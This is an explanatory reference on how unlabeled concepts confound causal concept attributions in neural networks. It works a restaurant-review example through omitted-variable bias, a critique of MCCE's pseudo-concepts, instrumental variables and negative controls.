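# Proximal causal inference for concept attribution in neural networks when some concepts are unlabeled

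## Concept attributions and the causal question they ask

A concept attribution is a claim about how much a human-understandable concept changes a neural network's output, such as the claim that praise for the service raises the score a model gives to a restaurant review. These claims are causal, but the data behind them usually come from texts in which concepts occur together. For example, diners who liked the waiter often liked the food too. If annotators have labeled the remarks about service but not those about food, a researcher comparing scores can attribute an effect of the food remarks to the service remarks, a problem statisticians call confounding.

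Biostatisticians and epidemiologists developed proximal causal inference for the same problem in medicine, where an unmeasured trait of patients, such as frailty, may influence both who gets a treatment and who recovers. Their method corrects for the missing variable by using two imperfect measurements related to it, called proxies. No published study appears to have applied the full two-proxy method to concept attribution, so anyone who proposes to do so has to justify its assumptions for that setting.

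### Networks, concepts and probes

A neural network turns an input, such as a text, into an output, such as a score, through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. These intermediate numbers are called activations. Developers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but nobody decides in advance what any particular activation will represent. A learned representation is the way the activations encode information about the input after training.

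Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information" that one can recognize across different contexts. Some of these concepts may have no human name. Attributions deal with named concepts, for which an annotator can write a concept label, a record of whether the concept is present in a given input. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict such a label from a network's activations.

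Concept labels cost money, and complete sets of them are rare. One of the fullest is in *CEBaB* (Abraham et al., 2022), a benchmark built from 2,299 restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers edited the reviews to change one aspect at a time, which brought the total to 15,089 texts, and five people labeled each text for its view of the food, service, ambiance and noise.

### A review classifier as a causal problem

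Suppose a classifier scores how favorable a restaurant review is. Annotators have marked which reviews praise the service, but not which praise the food. Both kinds of praise raise the score, and they tend to appear in the same reviews, perhaps because a restaurant that takes care over its food also takes care over its service, or because a diner in a good mood is more likely to praise both.

Causal inference has names for the parts of this example. Praise for the service is the treatment, A, which equals 1 when the praise is present and 0 when it is absent. The score is the outcome, Y. Praise for the food is the unlabeled concept, U. Concepts that annotators did record, such as complaints about noise, are measured covariates, X. U is a confounder: it affects the outcome, and it goes together with the treatment for some reason other than the treatment's own effects. (Abraham and colleagues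 use the letter U for something else, the whole state of affairs behind a review.)

In a causal diagram, each variable is a point and each direct influence is an arrow. The textbook diagram, which appears in *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026), has arrows from U to A, from U to Y, and from A to Y. The diagram for restaurant reviews is slightly longer. The diner's evening at the restaurant influences what they say about the service (A) and the food (U), these concepts shape the text, and the text alone determines the score (Y). No arrow runs from food praise to service praise, but the two are linked because the evening influences both. This creates a "backdoor path" that runs from A back to the evening, on to U, and through the text to Y. The path produces an association between A and Y that is not due to A's effect on Y. *MCCE* (Gao and Chen, 2024) draws the same path for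 concepts that lack annotations.

Holding the text itself constant does not solve this problem, even though the text contains every remark about the food. The text is downstream of A, just as the pixels of an image are downstream of the objects in it. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about image classifiers. Reviews with identical wording all receive the same score, so there is no variation left for the praise to explain.

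An intervention, written do(A = 1), sets the variable A to a chosen value, here 1, and removes the influence of its usual causes. E[Y | do(A = 1)] is what the average score would be if every review in the population praised the service, regardless of how the evening went. E[Y | A = 1] is the average score among the reviews that actually praise the service, which also praise the food more often than reviews in general do.

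The exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate is its estimand. Identification means showing that the distribution of the observed data, together with stated assumptions, fixes the value of the estimand. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) contains a simple case, about whether using a given mathematical concept helps a language model to solve a problem. Hard problems make both the use of the concept and a correct answer less likely, so a plain regression overstates the benefit. If the difficulty of each problem is on record, an analyst can compare like with like at each level of difficulty and then average over the levels. For the reviews, the same adjustment reads:

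E[Y | do(A = a)] = Σ E[Y | A = a, U = u, X = x] · P(U = u, X = x), summed over all values of u and x.

The equation holds when U and X together block every backdoor path, and when each value of A occurs at every combination of u and x, a condition called overlap. With food labels, an analyst could compute the right-hand side by counting. Without them, the left-hand side still has a definite value, but the analyst can't use this formula to compute it. Collecting more reviews with the same labels would not help, because those reviews would also lack food labels.

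### Three estimands that often pass for one another

When researchers report that a concept "matters" to a network, they may mean that a probe can decode it from the activations, that changing it in the input changes the output, or that editing an internal direction changes the output. These are different estimands, and a large value of one is weak evidence about the others.

Decodability is how well a probe can recover the concept from activations, measured for instance by its accuracy on reviews outside its training set. Barez and colleagues accept probing as evidence that information is present, but not as evidence that the model uses it. Later layers may not use what an earlier layer carries. The probe may also rely on a correlated property, as when a probe for service praise does well by detecting praise for the food. A common safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels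 and subtract its accuracy from the original result. This catches probes flexible enough to fit anything, but it doesn't catch a probe that relies on food praise, which would still do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones.

The causal concept effect is how much the output changes when the concept changes in the input. Goyal and colleagues introduced it under that name, and in the letters above it is

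CaCE = E[Y | do(A = 1)] − E[Y | do(A = 0)].

This is the average treatment effect of a clinical trial, with a concept in place of the drug and a model's output in place of the patient's health. It also has an individual version. Let t be a review that does not praise the service, s the state of affairs that gave rise to it, and f the network. Then

ICaCE(t) = E[f(text) | do(A = 1), S = s] − f(t).

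The expectation remains because the same diner could have worded the praise in many ways after the same evening. In practice, Abraham and colleagues estimate the quantity as f(t′) − f(t), where t′ is an edited version of the review. In one of their toy examples, changing a rude waiter to a friendly one while keeping the lobster and the decor the same raises the overall human rating from four stars to five. The individual concept effect is the corresponding difference in the network's scores, which could be larger, smaller or zero. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) stresses this distinction between a model's prediction and the attribute it predicts.

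Published definitions differ on whether other concepts may change along with the one under study. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) holds every other concept fixed. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) generates texts such as CVs from an explicit causal model, in which changing one concept also changes the concepts it causes. For the reviews, the two definitions give the same result as long as praising the waiter does not itself change how much a diner says about the food. When one concept does cause another, the definitions give different numbers, and the analyst has to choose one and should say which.

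The activation-edit effect is how much the output changes when someone alters the network's internal state. Typically a researcher takes the activations h at some layer, adds a multiple α of a fixed direction v, and runs the remaining layers g as usual, so the estimand is E[g(h + αv)] − E[g(h)]. A popular way to compute v is to subtract the average activations of inputs without the concept from the average activations of inputs with it. With the reviews, this method reproduces the original problem, because reviews that praise the service praise the food more often. Wherever food praise affects the activations, v will generally include some of that effect. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accordingly treat a successful edit as proof that v can be used to change the model's behavior, but not as sufficient evidence that v corresponds to a single concept inside the model.

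Probes and edits can give very different results on the same layer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared the two in a twelve-layer image model trained to count black shapes on a grid. In the last layers, probes on the image patches that contained a shape recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy, yet transplanting those activations from one image into another left the prediction unchanged. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but transplants could change the answer from one to two. The model was small and the images were artificial, but the mismatch held across 20 pairs of images. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in Qwen3 14B, one of the four language models it compares. Probes often recover a word's parent category reasonably well from directions that only weakly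 control which words the model predicts.

An experiment by Goyal and colleagues shows that the causal concept effect can disagree with a score based on internal directions. They trained a classifier to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Recoloring a bar did not change the network's prediction, so the causal concept effect of color was zero. TCAV, a widely used method that tests whether the output rises as activations move along a concept's learned direction, nonetheless gave color a score of 1.0, the highest possible. Goyal and colleagues tentatively attribute this score to the correlation between color and class.

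Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe a theoretical result that, under a suitable choice of geometry, unifies the direction that measures a concept and the direction that changes it. They note that the result covers only the network's last layer, whereas much of the practical work on probes and edits concerns the middle layers.

Loose wording makes the confusion worse. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. This was a pilot study, and its result depended on how the annotators interpreted verbs such as "encodes", so the share is a rough estimate.

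### Where the randomness comes from

A trained classifier returns the same score each time it receives the same text, so the averages and probabilities above reflect variation across the population of reviews. Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, observe that researchers can inspect every part of a network and still face the basic difficulty of causal inference, because they never see the text that the same diner would have written had the service been better. Some language models also introduce randomness by sampling their words. Toker and colleagues turn sampling off in their benchmark, which makes their individual effects exact.

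Goyal and colleagues trace the difficulty to the step from concepts to input, which happens in the world and whose equations nobody knows. The step from input to output is fully known, since anyone with the model can run it. This gives an analyst an advantage over a doctor, who sees only one outcome per patient. An analyst with access to the network can score any text, including texts no diner wrote, and can sometimes intervene directly instead of using proxies.

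A causal concept effect therefore depends on both the network and the population of inputs. Suppose scores are capped at five stars. Praise for the service then can't add much to the score of a review that already raves about the food, so the average effect will be smaller for reviews of excellent restaurants than for mediocre ones, even though the network is the same.

### What a trustworthy attribution would be

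The question is whether two imperfect proxies can recover the causal concept effect of a labeled concept when an unlabeled concept is associated with it and also affects the output. The proxies might come from the data or from the network's own activations. The target is the average effect over a population. A claim about what would have happened to one particular review is counterfactual, and Joshi and colleagues place it on a higher rung of evidence, where average effects alone are not enough.

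An attribution can be trusted in a limited but useful sense when it comes with a stated estimand and population, a list of the assumptions under which the estimate would equal that estimand apart from sampling error, and some reason outside the estimate itself to believe those assumptions. Assumptions are unavoidable. In *CausaLM* (2020), an early method for estimating concept effects from purely observational data, the choice of which other concepts to control for depended on an assumed causal diagram. Bjøru and colleagues likewise tie the faithfulness of an explanation to its assumptions and its vocabulary of concepts, so a correct number can mislead a reader who assumes a different context.

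Some users only need to know which concept changes have larger effects. For them, Toker and colleagues propose order-faithfulness, which tests whether an explanation ranks the effects of different concept changes correctly, whatever scale it uses. Confounding can make an explanation fail this standard too. If unlabeled food praise inflates the apparent effect of service, service may rank above noise even though noise has the larger effect on the score. Neither standard measures the quality of the classifier, and a trustworthy attribution may well show that a model relies on something it should ignore.

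## How an unlabeled concept biases an attribution

Omitted-variable bias is the error in an estimated effect caused by leaving out a variable, such as unlabeled food praise, that affects the outcome and is associated with the treatment. In a linear model, a short calculation gives the size of this error.

### The bias in a linear model

Suppose a review's score follows Y = α + βA + γU + ε. Here β is the effect of praising the service, γ is the effect of praising the food, and ε is leftover variation that averages zero at every combination of A and U. Subtracting the average score of reviews without service praise from the average score of reviews with it gives

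E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = β + γδ, where δ = E[U | A = 1] − E[U | A = 0].

The term δ is the gap in how often the two groups praise the food, and the bias is γδ. The bias is zero if food praise has no effect on the score or is equally common in both groups. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) calls this Cochran's formula, although Cochran credited it to Ronald Fisher's 1925 work.

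Adjusting for measured covariates changes δ but not the formula. If annotators recorded complaints about noise, δ becomes the gap in food praise that remains after the regression also adjusts for those complaints. An extra label therefore helps only to the extent that it accounts for the link between food and service. *Long Story Short* (2021) extends the formula to nonlinear models and uses it to bound the bias.

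### The running example in numbers

The same numbers will serve for the rest of this reference. Half of all reviews praise the food, so P(U = 1) = 0.5. Service praise appears in 80% of the reviews that praise the food and in 20% of those that don't. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.2 + 0.1A + 0.5U. In 1,000 reviews, these proportions give:

| | Praises the food (U = 1) | Does not praise the food (U = 0) |
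|---|---|---|
| Praises the service (A = 1) | 400 reviews, average score 0.8 | 100 reviews, average score 0.3 |
| Does not praise the service (A = 0) | 100 reviews, average score 0.7 | 400 reviews, average score 0.2 |

Within either column, service praise raises the score by 0.10, which is the true effect. Without food labels, the analyst can compare only the rows, which average 0.70 (top) and 0.30 (bottom). The raw difference is therefore 0.40, four times the true effect. The formula gives the same excess of 0.30, since γ is 0.5 and δ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If every review in the population praised the service, half would still praise the food, and the average score would be 0.55, which is 0.10 higher than if none praised the service (0.45).

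The bias can also reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Suppose service praise appeared in 20% of the reviews that praise the food and 80% of the others, perhaps because diners who have nothing good to say about the food mention the friendly waiter instead. The raw difference would then be 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20, and service praise would seem to lower the network's output.

### Four roles for an unlabeled concept

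Whether an unlabeled concept biases an attribution depends on how the concept relates to A and on which effect the analyst wants to estimate.

In the running example, food praise is a confounder, so the raw difference is wrong whether or not the analyst wants to include the consequences of A.

Suppose instead that writing a kind word about the waiter puts diners in a generous mood, so they go on to praise the food. Food praise is then a mediator, meaning that A causes it and some of A's effect on the score passes through it. The table above fits this situation equally well, but 0.40 is now the correct total effect of service praise, and 0.10 is the effect with the food remarks held fixed. Even with complete food labels, the analyst could not use the table to tell which situation is real and would need to know how people write reviews.

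An unlabeled concept can also be part of what the label A means. Annotators might count "our meal came quickly" as praise for the service without recording speed separately. Speed then doesn't bias the estimated effect of service praise as the annotators defined it, but it does bias an estimate of the effect of praising friendliness alone. Separating speed from friendliness can be impossible. If every review that praises speed counts as praising the service, no review has U = 1 and A = 0, and the overlap condition fails.

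Finally, the concept may affect the score but be unrelated to A. Praise for the view from the window could be equally common whatever the diner says about the waiter, in which case δ is zero. Leaving the view out then makes the estimate of the average effect noisier but doesn't bias it.

| Role of the unlabeled concept | Does the raw difference misstate the effect of A with other concepts held fixed? | Does it misstate the effect of A including its consequences? |
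|---|---|---|
| Confounder | Yes | Yes |
| Consequence of A | Yes | No |
| Part of what A means | Only for a narrower concept than the label | Only for a narrower concept than the label |
| Cause of Y unrelated to A | No | No |

Probes and activation edits can also pick up U whenever it is associated with A, so U can affect their results in any role except the unrelated cause.

Even under confounding, 0.40 is the right answer for someone who wants to know how reviews with service praise tend to score. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) studies how an attribute of a text, such as humor, affects its readers. It distinguishes the natural effect, which includes whatever usually comes with the attribute, from the isolated effect, which compares texts with and without the attribute when the rest of the text has the same distribution in both. With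 the network in place of the reader, the natural effect of service praise is 0.40 and the isolated effect is 0.10. A concept attribution is usually a claim about the isolated effect.

### How CEBaB scores explanations

Measuring an attribution's error requires cases where the true effect is known. CEBaB, the 2022 benchmark of edited restaurant reviews, supplies approximate effects. It labels each aspect of a review as positive, negative or unknown. Each edit was meant to change a single aspect, so the benchmark targets effects with other concepts held fixed. For 99% of the edits crowdworkers made, a majority of the five labelers agreed that the text had the intended label.

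Abraham and colleagues score an explanation method on pairs of texts that come from the same original and differ in the label of one aspect. For each text, the network outputs a list of probabilities, one for each star rating. The reference effect is the list of differences between the two texts' probabilities. The method has to predict this effect without seeing the second text, and its error is the distance between the predicted and reference lists, averaged over many pairs. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the effects, norm difference compares only their sizes, and L2 (straight-line) distance reflects both.

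For a version of the language model BERT, changing a review's comments on food from negative to positive raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, and the same change for service raised it by 1.42 stars. Human ratings rose by 1.84 and 0.98 stars, so the network reacted more strongly to service than people did. Most of the explanation methods that Abraham and colleagues tested did worse than a simple baseline that looks up another review with the desired labels and treats it as the edited text.

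Earlier researchers got the best explanations on CEBaB by asking a language model to write the edited review. But on the LIBERTy benchmark of 2026, whose causal models have at least eight concepts each, Toker and colleagues found that edits by language models had an average error of 0.55, against 0.34 for a method that searches for similar existing texts. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models do well on CEBaB by imitating human editors. A good CEBaB score may therefore partly reflect skill at predicting what a crowdworker would write.

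### MCCE and its pseudo-concepts

In 2024, Gao and Chen used CEBaB to test MCCE, the Missingness-aware Causal Concept Explainer, which they designed for data with some unlabeled concepts. Their causal graph has the same form as the diagram for the restaurant reviews. They assume that a weighted sum of all the concepts would reproduce the network's output exactly, and they point out that omitting some concepts biases the weights on the others.

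To compensate, they turn to the network's last hidden state, a list of activations that they expect to carry information about every concept. Let H be a table of these activations, with one row per review, and C the matching table of labels. The pseudo-concepts are

(I − P)H, where P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ.

Multiplying H by P replaces each column of activations with its best linear prediction from the labels. Subtracting that prediction leaves a remainder orthogonal to the labels, meaning it has no linear association with any of them across the training reviews. Gao and Chen then use least squares to predict the network's output from the labels and pseudo-concepts together. To estimate the effect of an edit, they change the label in the fitted formula and subtract the network's actual output for the original review from the result.

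They hid each of the four aspects in turn, and then each pair of aspects, and compared MCCE with two main baselines. The S-Learner predicts the network's output from the remaining labels alone. The Causal Proxy Model learns from pairs of original and edited reviews, which MCCE does not need. The L2 errors were as follows, with lower numbers better:

| Network | Hidden aspects | S-Learner | Causal Proxy Model | MCCE |
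|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | One | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| BERT | Two | 1.29 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| RoBERTa | One | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| RoBERTa | Two | 1.30 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 | One | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 | Two | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

MCCE beat the S-Learner in every row and roughly tied with the Causal Proxy Model. Its clearest lead over the Causal Proxy Model was in cosine distance with two aspects hidden, where it scored 0.56 against 0.60 for BERT and 0.50 against 0.55 for Llama 3. Differences of a few hundredths are about as large as the standard deviations that Gao and Chen report. For Llama 3 with one aspect hidden, all the baselines have exactly the same cosine errors and standard deviations as for RoBERTa, which looks like a copying error.

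### Why orthogonal pseudo-concepts leave the bias in place

Gao and Chen regard the S-Learner as MCCE without the pseudo-concepts, and they take the gap between the two as evidence that pseudo-concepts reduce the bias from hidden concepts. A standard regression theorem makes that inference hard to accept. The argument below is this reference's own derivation, not a published criticism.

The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem gives a two-step way to find the coefficient on A in a regression with several variables. The first step is to regress A on the other variables and keep the residual, the part of A they can't predict. The second is to regress the outcome on that residual alone. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states the theorem for whole populations as well as samples. *Linear Model and Extensions* gives the corollary that if the other variables are orthogonal to A, leaving them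 out doesn't change A's coefficient, because the residual is A itself.

In the running example, the best linear prediction of food praise from service praise is 0.2 + 0.6A. Subtracting it from U gives a pseudo-concept Q = U − 0.2 − 0.6A. No pseudo-concept could be more informative, since anyone who knows A and Q can work out U exactly. Replacing U in the formula for the average score gives

0.2 + 0.1A + 0.5(Q + 0.2 + 0.6A) = 0.3 + 0.4A + 0.5Q.

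The coefficient on A is still 0.40, whereas including U itself would have lowered it to 0.10. The bias comes from the part of food praise that is correlated with service praise. The orthogonality step removes that part from the pseudo-concept, so its effect stays in the coefficient on A. A pseudo-concept can therefore only represent causes of the score that have no linear association with the labels, such as praise for the view, and omitting those causes did not bias the coefficient.

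MCCE's better scores may instead come from the way it calculates an effect. Like Gao and Chen's version of the S-Learner, MCCE subtracts the network's actual output from a prediction, so any error in fitting the original review ends up in the estimated effect. Pseudo-concepts improve the fit, so they can reduce the measured error even if the coefficients stay the same.

In the running example, the network scores a review with neither kind of praise at 0.2. A regression on A alone predicts 0.7 for a review with service praise, so the estimated effect is 0.50. For a review that praises only the food, which the network scores at 0.7, the estimate is zero. With Q in the regression, the estimate is 0.40 in both cases. The true effect is always 0.10, so the average error across the population falls from 0.34 to 0.30, even though the coefficient on A is exactly as biased. Abraham and colleagues'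 original S-Learner subtracts its own prediction for the original review, not the network's output. Here it also estimates 0.40 every time, so its average error is the same as that of the regression with Q.

The derivation applies only to least squares, but the S-Learner in Gao and Chen's experiments uses logistic regression, so the two methods differ in more than the pseudo-concepts. Gao and Chen's formula for new reviews also recalculates the projection with the edited label, which can shift the pseudo-concepts. This shift could raise or lower the error, but nothing in the method ties it to the effect of the hidden concept. The theorem shows only that exactly orthogonal pseudo-concepts cannot have corrected the least-squares coefficients. A fairer comparison would use least squares for both methods, hold the pseudo-concepts fixed, and score each method by the difference between its own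 two predictions, in which case the two should score the same.

In *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about a related problem. They study networks that estimate how an image relates to an outcome when a recorded covariate also affects the outcome. In one of their examples, a network predicts alcohol misuse from brain scans. Men have higher rates of misuse for social reasons, so a network that can infer sex from a scan will give any male-looking brain a higher probability of misuse. A popular remedy is to remove the correlation between the covariate and the network's predictions after training. They prove that this generally leaves some bias. In their simulations, the remaining bias grew with the strength of the covariate's effect, even though the predictions were uncorrelated with the covariate.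 Their solution adds the covariate to the network's final layer as a separate term, so it requires a recorded covariate.

### Adjusting for the representation itself

Skipping the orthogonality step and adjusting for the hidden state directly may not solve the problem. The hidden state also encodes service praise, and the network computes its output from that state, so a regression on A and the entire hidden state could leave A with a coefficient near zero, for the same reason that holding the text constant does.

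A more careful version would adjust for a representation of everything in the text except A. Lin and colleagues find a tradeoff in this approach. A more detailed representation omits less that matters to the outcome (they call this fidelity), but it also makes A easier to predict from the rest of the text, which threatens overlap. Their estimator combines an outcome model with weights that are larger for texts whose value of A is more unusual given everything else. In the running example with U known, each review that praises the service but not the food gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. If the probability of service praise given the representation were 1% for some reviews, the few that did praise the service would each get a weight of 100, and a handful of texts could determine the result.

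Lin and colleagues' 2024 work goes beyond MCCE by treating the information missing from a representation as a source of bias. It includes a measure of how much information could be missing before the sign of an estimate came into doubt, but it doesn't recover the missing concept.

### An earlier method that relies on the class label

Gao and Chen describe MCCE as the first framework for estimating concept effects that accounts for unobserved concepts. Four years earlier, Bahadori and Heckerman (2020) had already addressed hidden confounders and incomplete sets of concepts in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, although they considered a different kind of confounder. They worked with concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts from an input such as a photograph and then predict the input's class from those concepts.

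Something in the background might influence both the photograph and the annotators' concept labels. In a collection of bird photographs with 312 labeled concepts, a model could predict 112 of the concepts more accurately from the image than from the bird's species. Random noise in the labels could explain this, but so could a hidden variable that affects both image and labels and is unrelated to the species.

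Bahadori and Heckerman adapt the method of instrumental variables. An instrument is a variable associated with the treatment but independent of the confounder, and they use the class label as the instrument. They model each recorded concept as c = d + h(u), where d is the part related to the class and h(u) is contamination from the hidden variable u. In the first stage, they predict the concepts from the class alone. Because u is independent of the class, the contamination averages to the same constant for every class, and the rest of the prediction reflects d. In the second stage, they train a network to predict these cleaned concepts from the image, then predict the class from the network's output.

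On artificial data with known concepts, the ordinary procedure stayed biased no matter how many examples it used. The two-stage procedure came closer to the true concepts. When the hidden variable and the class affected the concepts in orthogonal directions, it recovered the concepts perfectly as the data grew. The method also works when the concept set is incomplete, because its causal graph allows the image to contain information about the class that no labeled concept captures.

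The independence assumption, however, fails in the restaurant example, because the class would be the overall rating and the hidden variable would be praise for the food, which is strongly related to the rating. Averaging the service labels within each rating would mix food praise into the supposedly clean concept. The same problem arises whenever the output serves as the instrument and an unlabeled concept affects the output. Still, unlike MCCE, the method adds a variable with a stated reason to think it is free of the confounding, and an analyst can assess that reason in each application.

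## Negative controls: detecting bias without removing it

An analyst without food labels can't calculate the bias in the estimated effect of service praise, but may still detect it. Epidemiologists often use a negative control, an extra variable that has no causal link of the kind under study. If the analyst finds an association with this variable anyway, something other than a causal effect must have produced it.

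Marc Lipsitch, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and Ted Cohen popularized the term "negative control" in epidemiology in 2010. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), the three took the idea from laboratory scientists, who often repeat an experiment without its key ingredient. Any result that still appears must come from some other part of the procedure.

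### What makes a control valid

A negative control outcome is a variable that the treatment does not affect. A negative control exposure is a variable that does not affect the outcome, except possibly through the treatment. For example, in studies of air pollution and health, the Sentinel Initiative's *Negative Control Proximal Causal Learning* suggests past health as a control outcome and future pollution as a control exposure, because the future cannot affect the past.

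Lipsitch and colleagues also require the control to share its sources of bias with the relation under study. For a negative control outcome, this means the unmeasured variables linking A to Y should also link A to the control. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, only 4.3% of which explained why the control should share the bias.

With a negative control outcome W, the argument for bias has three premises and a conclusion:

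1. A has no effect on W.
2. Whatever else links A and W also links A and Y.
3. A and W are associated in the data, even after adjustment for the measured covariates X.
4. Therefore something besides A's own effect links A and Y, and the estimated effect of A is probably biased.

Only premise 3 can be checked directly against the data. The other premises rest on subject knowledge, and premise 2 can fail for reasons unrelated to confounding. If the same annotators recorded both A and W, and some of them ticked every box, A and W would be associated even if diners' remarks about food and service were unrelated. *Negative controls* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023) mentions measurement error, missing data and sample selection as other possible sources of a false alarm.

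Finding no association between A and W is weaker evidence. To conclude that A and Y are unconfounded, an analyst must assume the reverse of premise 2, that whatever confounds A and Y also links A and W. Even if that holds, two biases may cancel out, or the sample may be too small to reveal the association. Penning de Vries and Groenwold add that a slight bias in the control can accompany a large bias in the estimate of interest. For example, if W equaled 1 in 52% of the reviews that praise the food and 48% of the others, its average would differ by only 0.024 between reviews with and without service praise. In 1,000 reviews, the standard error of that difference is about 0.03, so the analyst would probably not detect it. The bias in the estimated effect of service praise would still be 0.30.

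### Influenza vaccines that seemed to work before the influenza season

Many observational studies had found that older people vaccinated against influenza were much less likely to die or be hospitalized during the influenza season than unvaccinated ones. But healthier people might have been more likely to get vaccinated, which could explain the difference. Lisa Jackson and colleagues tested this explanation in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006).

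They followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over during an eight-year period and compared vaccinated with unvaccinated people before, during and after each influenza season. An influenza vaccine should have little effect when the virus is not circulating, so the months before the season served as the negative control. They were a good control because poor health raises the risk of death in those months too. The table gives the risk for vaccinated people divided by the risk for unvaccinated people, so a value below 1 looks like protection. The 95% confidence intervals are in parentheses.

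| Period | Death from any cause | Hospitalization for pneumonia or influenza |
|---|---|---|
| Before the season | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) |
| During the season | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) |
| After the season | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |

Vaccinated people had a 61% lower risk of death before the season, when the vaccine had almost nothing to prevent. During the season, the apparent protection was smaller. Adjusting for the diagnoses in people's medical records didn't help, because it moved the estimates further from 1 in all three periods.

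Jackson and colleagues concluded that relatively healthy seniors were more likely to get vaccinated, and that this bias was large enough to account for the entire association during the season. The vaccine could still have had a real benefit. Baxter, Ray and Fireman (2010), in *Effect of influenza vaccination on hospitalizations*, also found lower hospitalization among vaccinated people before the season, but the association grew stronger when influenza arrived. They estimated that vaccination prevented 8.5% of hospitalizations for pneumonia and influenza among people aged 65 and over.

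### A negative control for the restaurant reviews

For the review classifier, we need a variable that is related to food praise but that service praise does not affect. Suppose diners can tick a box on the review site to recommend a dish, and let W equal 1 when they do. Diners who praise the food tick the box 90% of the time, and the others 20%. Given what a diner says about the food, W is unrelated to what they say about the service.

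Among reviews that praise the service, 80% also praise the food, so the average of W is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. Among the other reviews, it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34. Service praise has no effect on W, so the difference of 0.42 must come from food praise. The analyst can therefore learn, without any food labels, that comparing scores by service praise also compares reviews with different amounts of food praise.

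However, the difference in W does not depend on the network. If the classifier ignored food praise, the difference would still be 0.42, but the estimated effect of service praise would be unbiased. The analyst therefore also needs a reason to think that the network responds to food praise. One clue would be higher scores for reviews with W = 1 than for reviews with W = 0 and the same service label.

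Suppose W is instead a coin toss for each review. Service praise has no effect on the coin, so premise 1 holds. The coin comes up heads about half the time in both groups, so the analyst finds no difference and the test passes. But the raw effect of 0.40 is still four times the true one. The test could not have detected this bias with any number of reviews, because the coin is unrelated to food praise.

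### Random baselines in interpretability

Most controls in interpretability research, like the coin toss, test whether a method finds structure where none exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the emotions in the photographs because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The paper reproduces the problem with a version of BERT with random weights. On 300 sentences from movie reviews, the model's activations had nominally significant correlations with sentiment, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

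Running the same analysis on a randomized network and reporting only what the trained network adds would not remove the confounding in the restaurant reviews. Suppose a randomized classifier gives similar scores to all reviews, whatever they praise. Its raw difference would be near zero and the trained classifier's would be 0.40, so the analyst would attribute the whole 0.40 to service praise, even though part of it comes from the trained classifier's response to food praise.

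The random-label safeguard for probes has the same limitation. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced these control tasks in 2019, and *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a common variant, which shuffles the training labels while keeping the number of each label the same. In the running example, a probe that detects only food praise would correctly predict whether the service is praised in 80% of the reviews, against about 50% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The 30-point gap would look like evidence that the network represents service praise.

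*Excess Separability* (2026) adds a more demanding comparison. It tests whether a benchmark's questions were in a language model's training data by using a probe to separate two sets of items. Besides randomizing the labels, it requires comparing the probe with the strongest classifier built from surface differences between the sets, to check whether those differences alone could explain the separation. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) adapts negative controls more directly, by checking whether a model also predicts something that it should not. For the restaurant reviews, an analyst could test whether the service probe's output predicts W among reviews with the same service label. If it does, the probe is probably picking up food praise.

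Random directions are a common baseline for activation edits. A random direction will probably change the score much less than a service direction of the same length. But the service direction usually captures some food praise too, and we can't tell from the comparison how much of the larger change comes from that praise.

TCAV, the method that gave color a perfect score in Goyal and colleagues' experiment with colored bars, usually comes with a baseline of directions learned from random images. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) shows that this baseline can miss confounding. The researchers trained classifiers to detect a single visual concept, such as a blue-whitish veil over the skin, so they would know which concept an explanation should identify. For the veil, they compared images with high and low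 values of an automatic label, but the label was close to zero for almost every image. The two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in the veil label, compared with 1.22 in the label for visible blood vessels.

In six of eight settings, TCAV nevertheless ranked the veil first, and the veil's score differed significantly from those of the random directions. This was enough to pass the test set by Rahman and colleagues. They explain that TCAV's example images came from the same veil label as the classifier's training data, so both contained the same confounding. Another method, which edits images with a generative model, produced a different result. Increasing the veil raised the classifier's output by 1.2 units, and increasing the blood vessels raised it by 4.9. The comparison is imperfect because the veil edit also changed other concepts.

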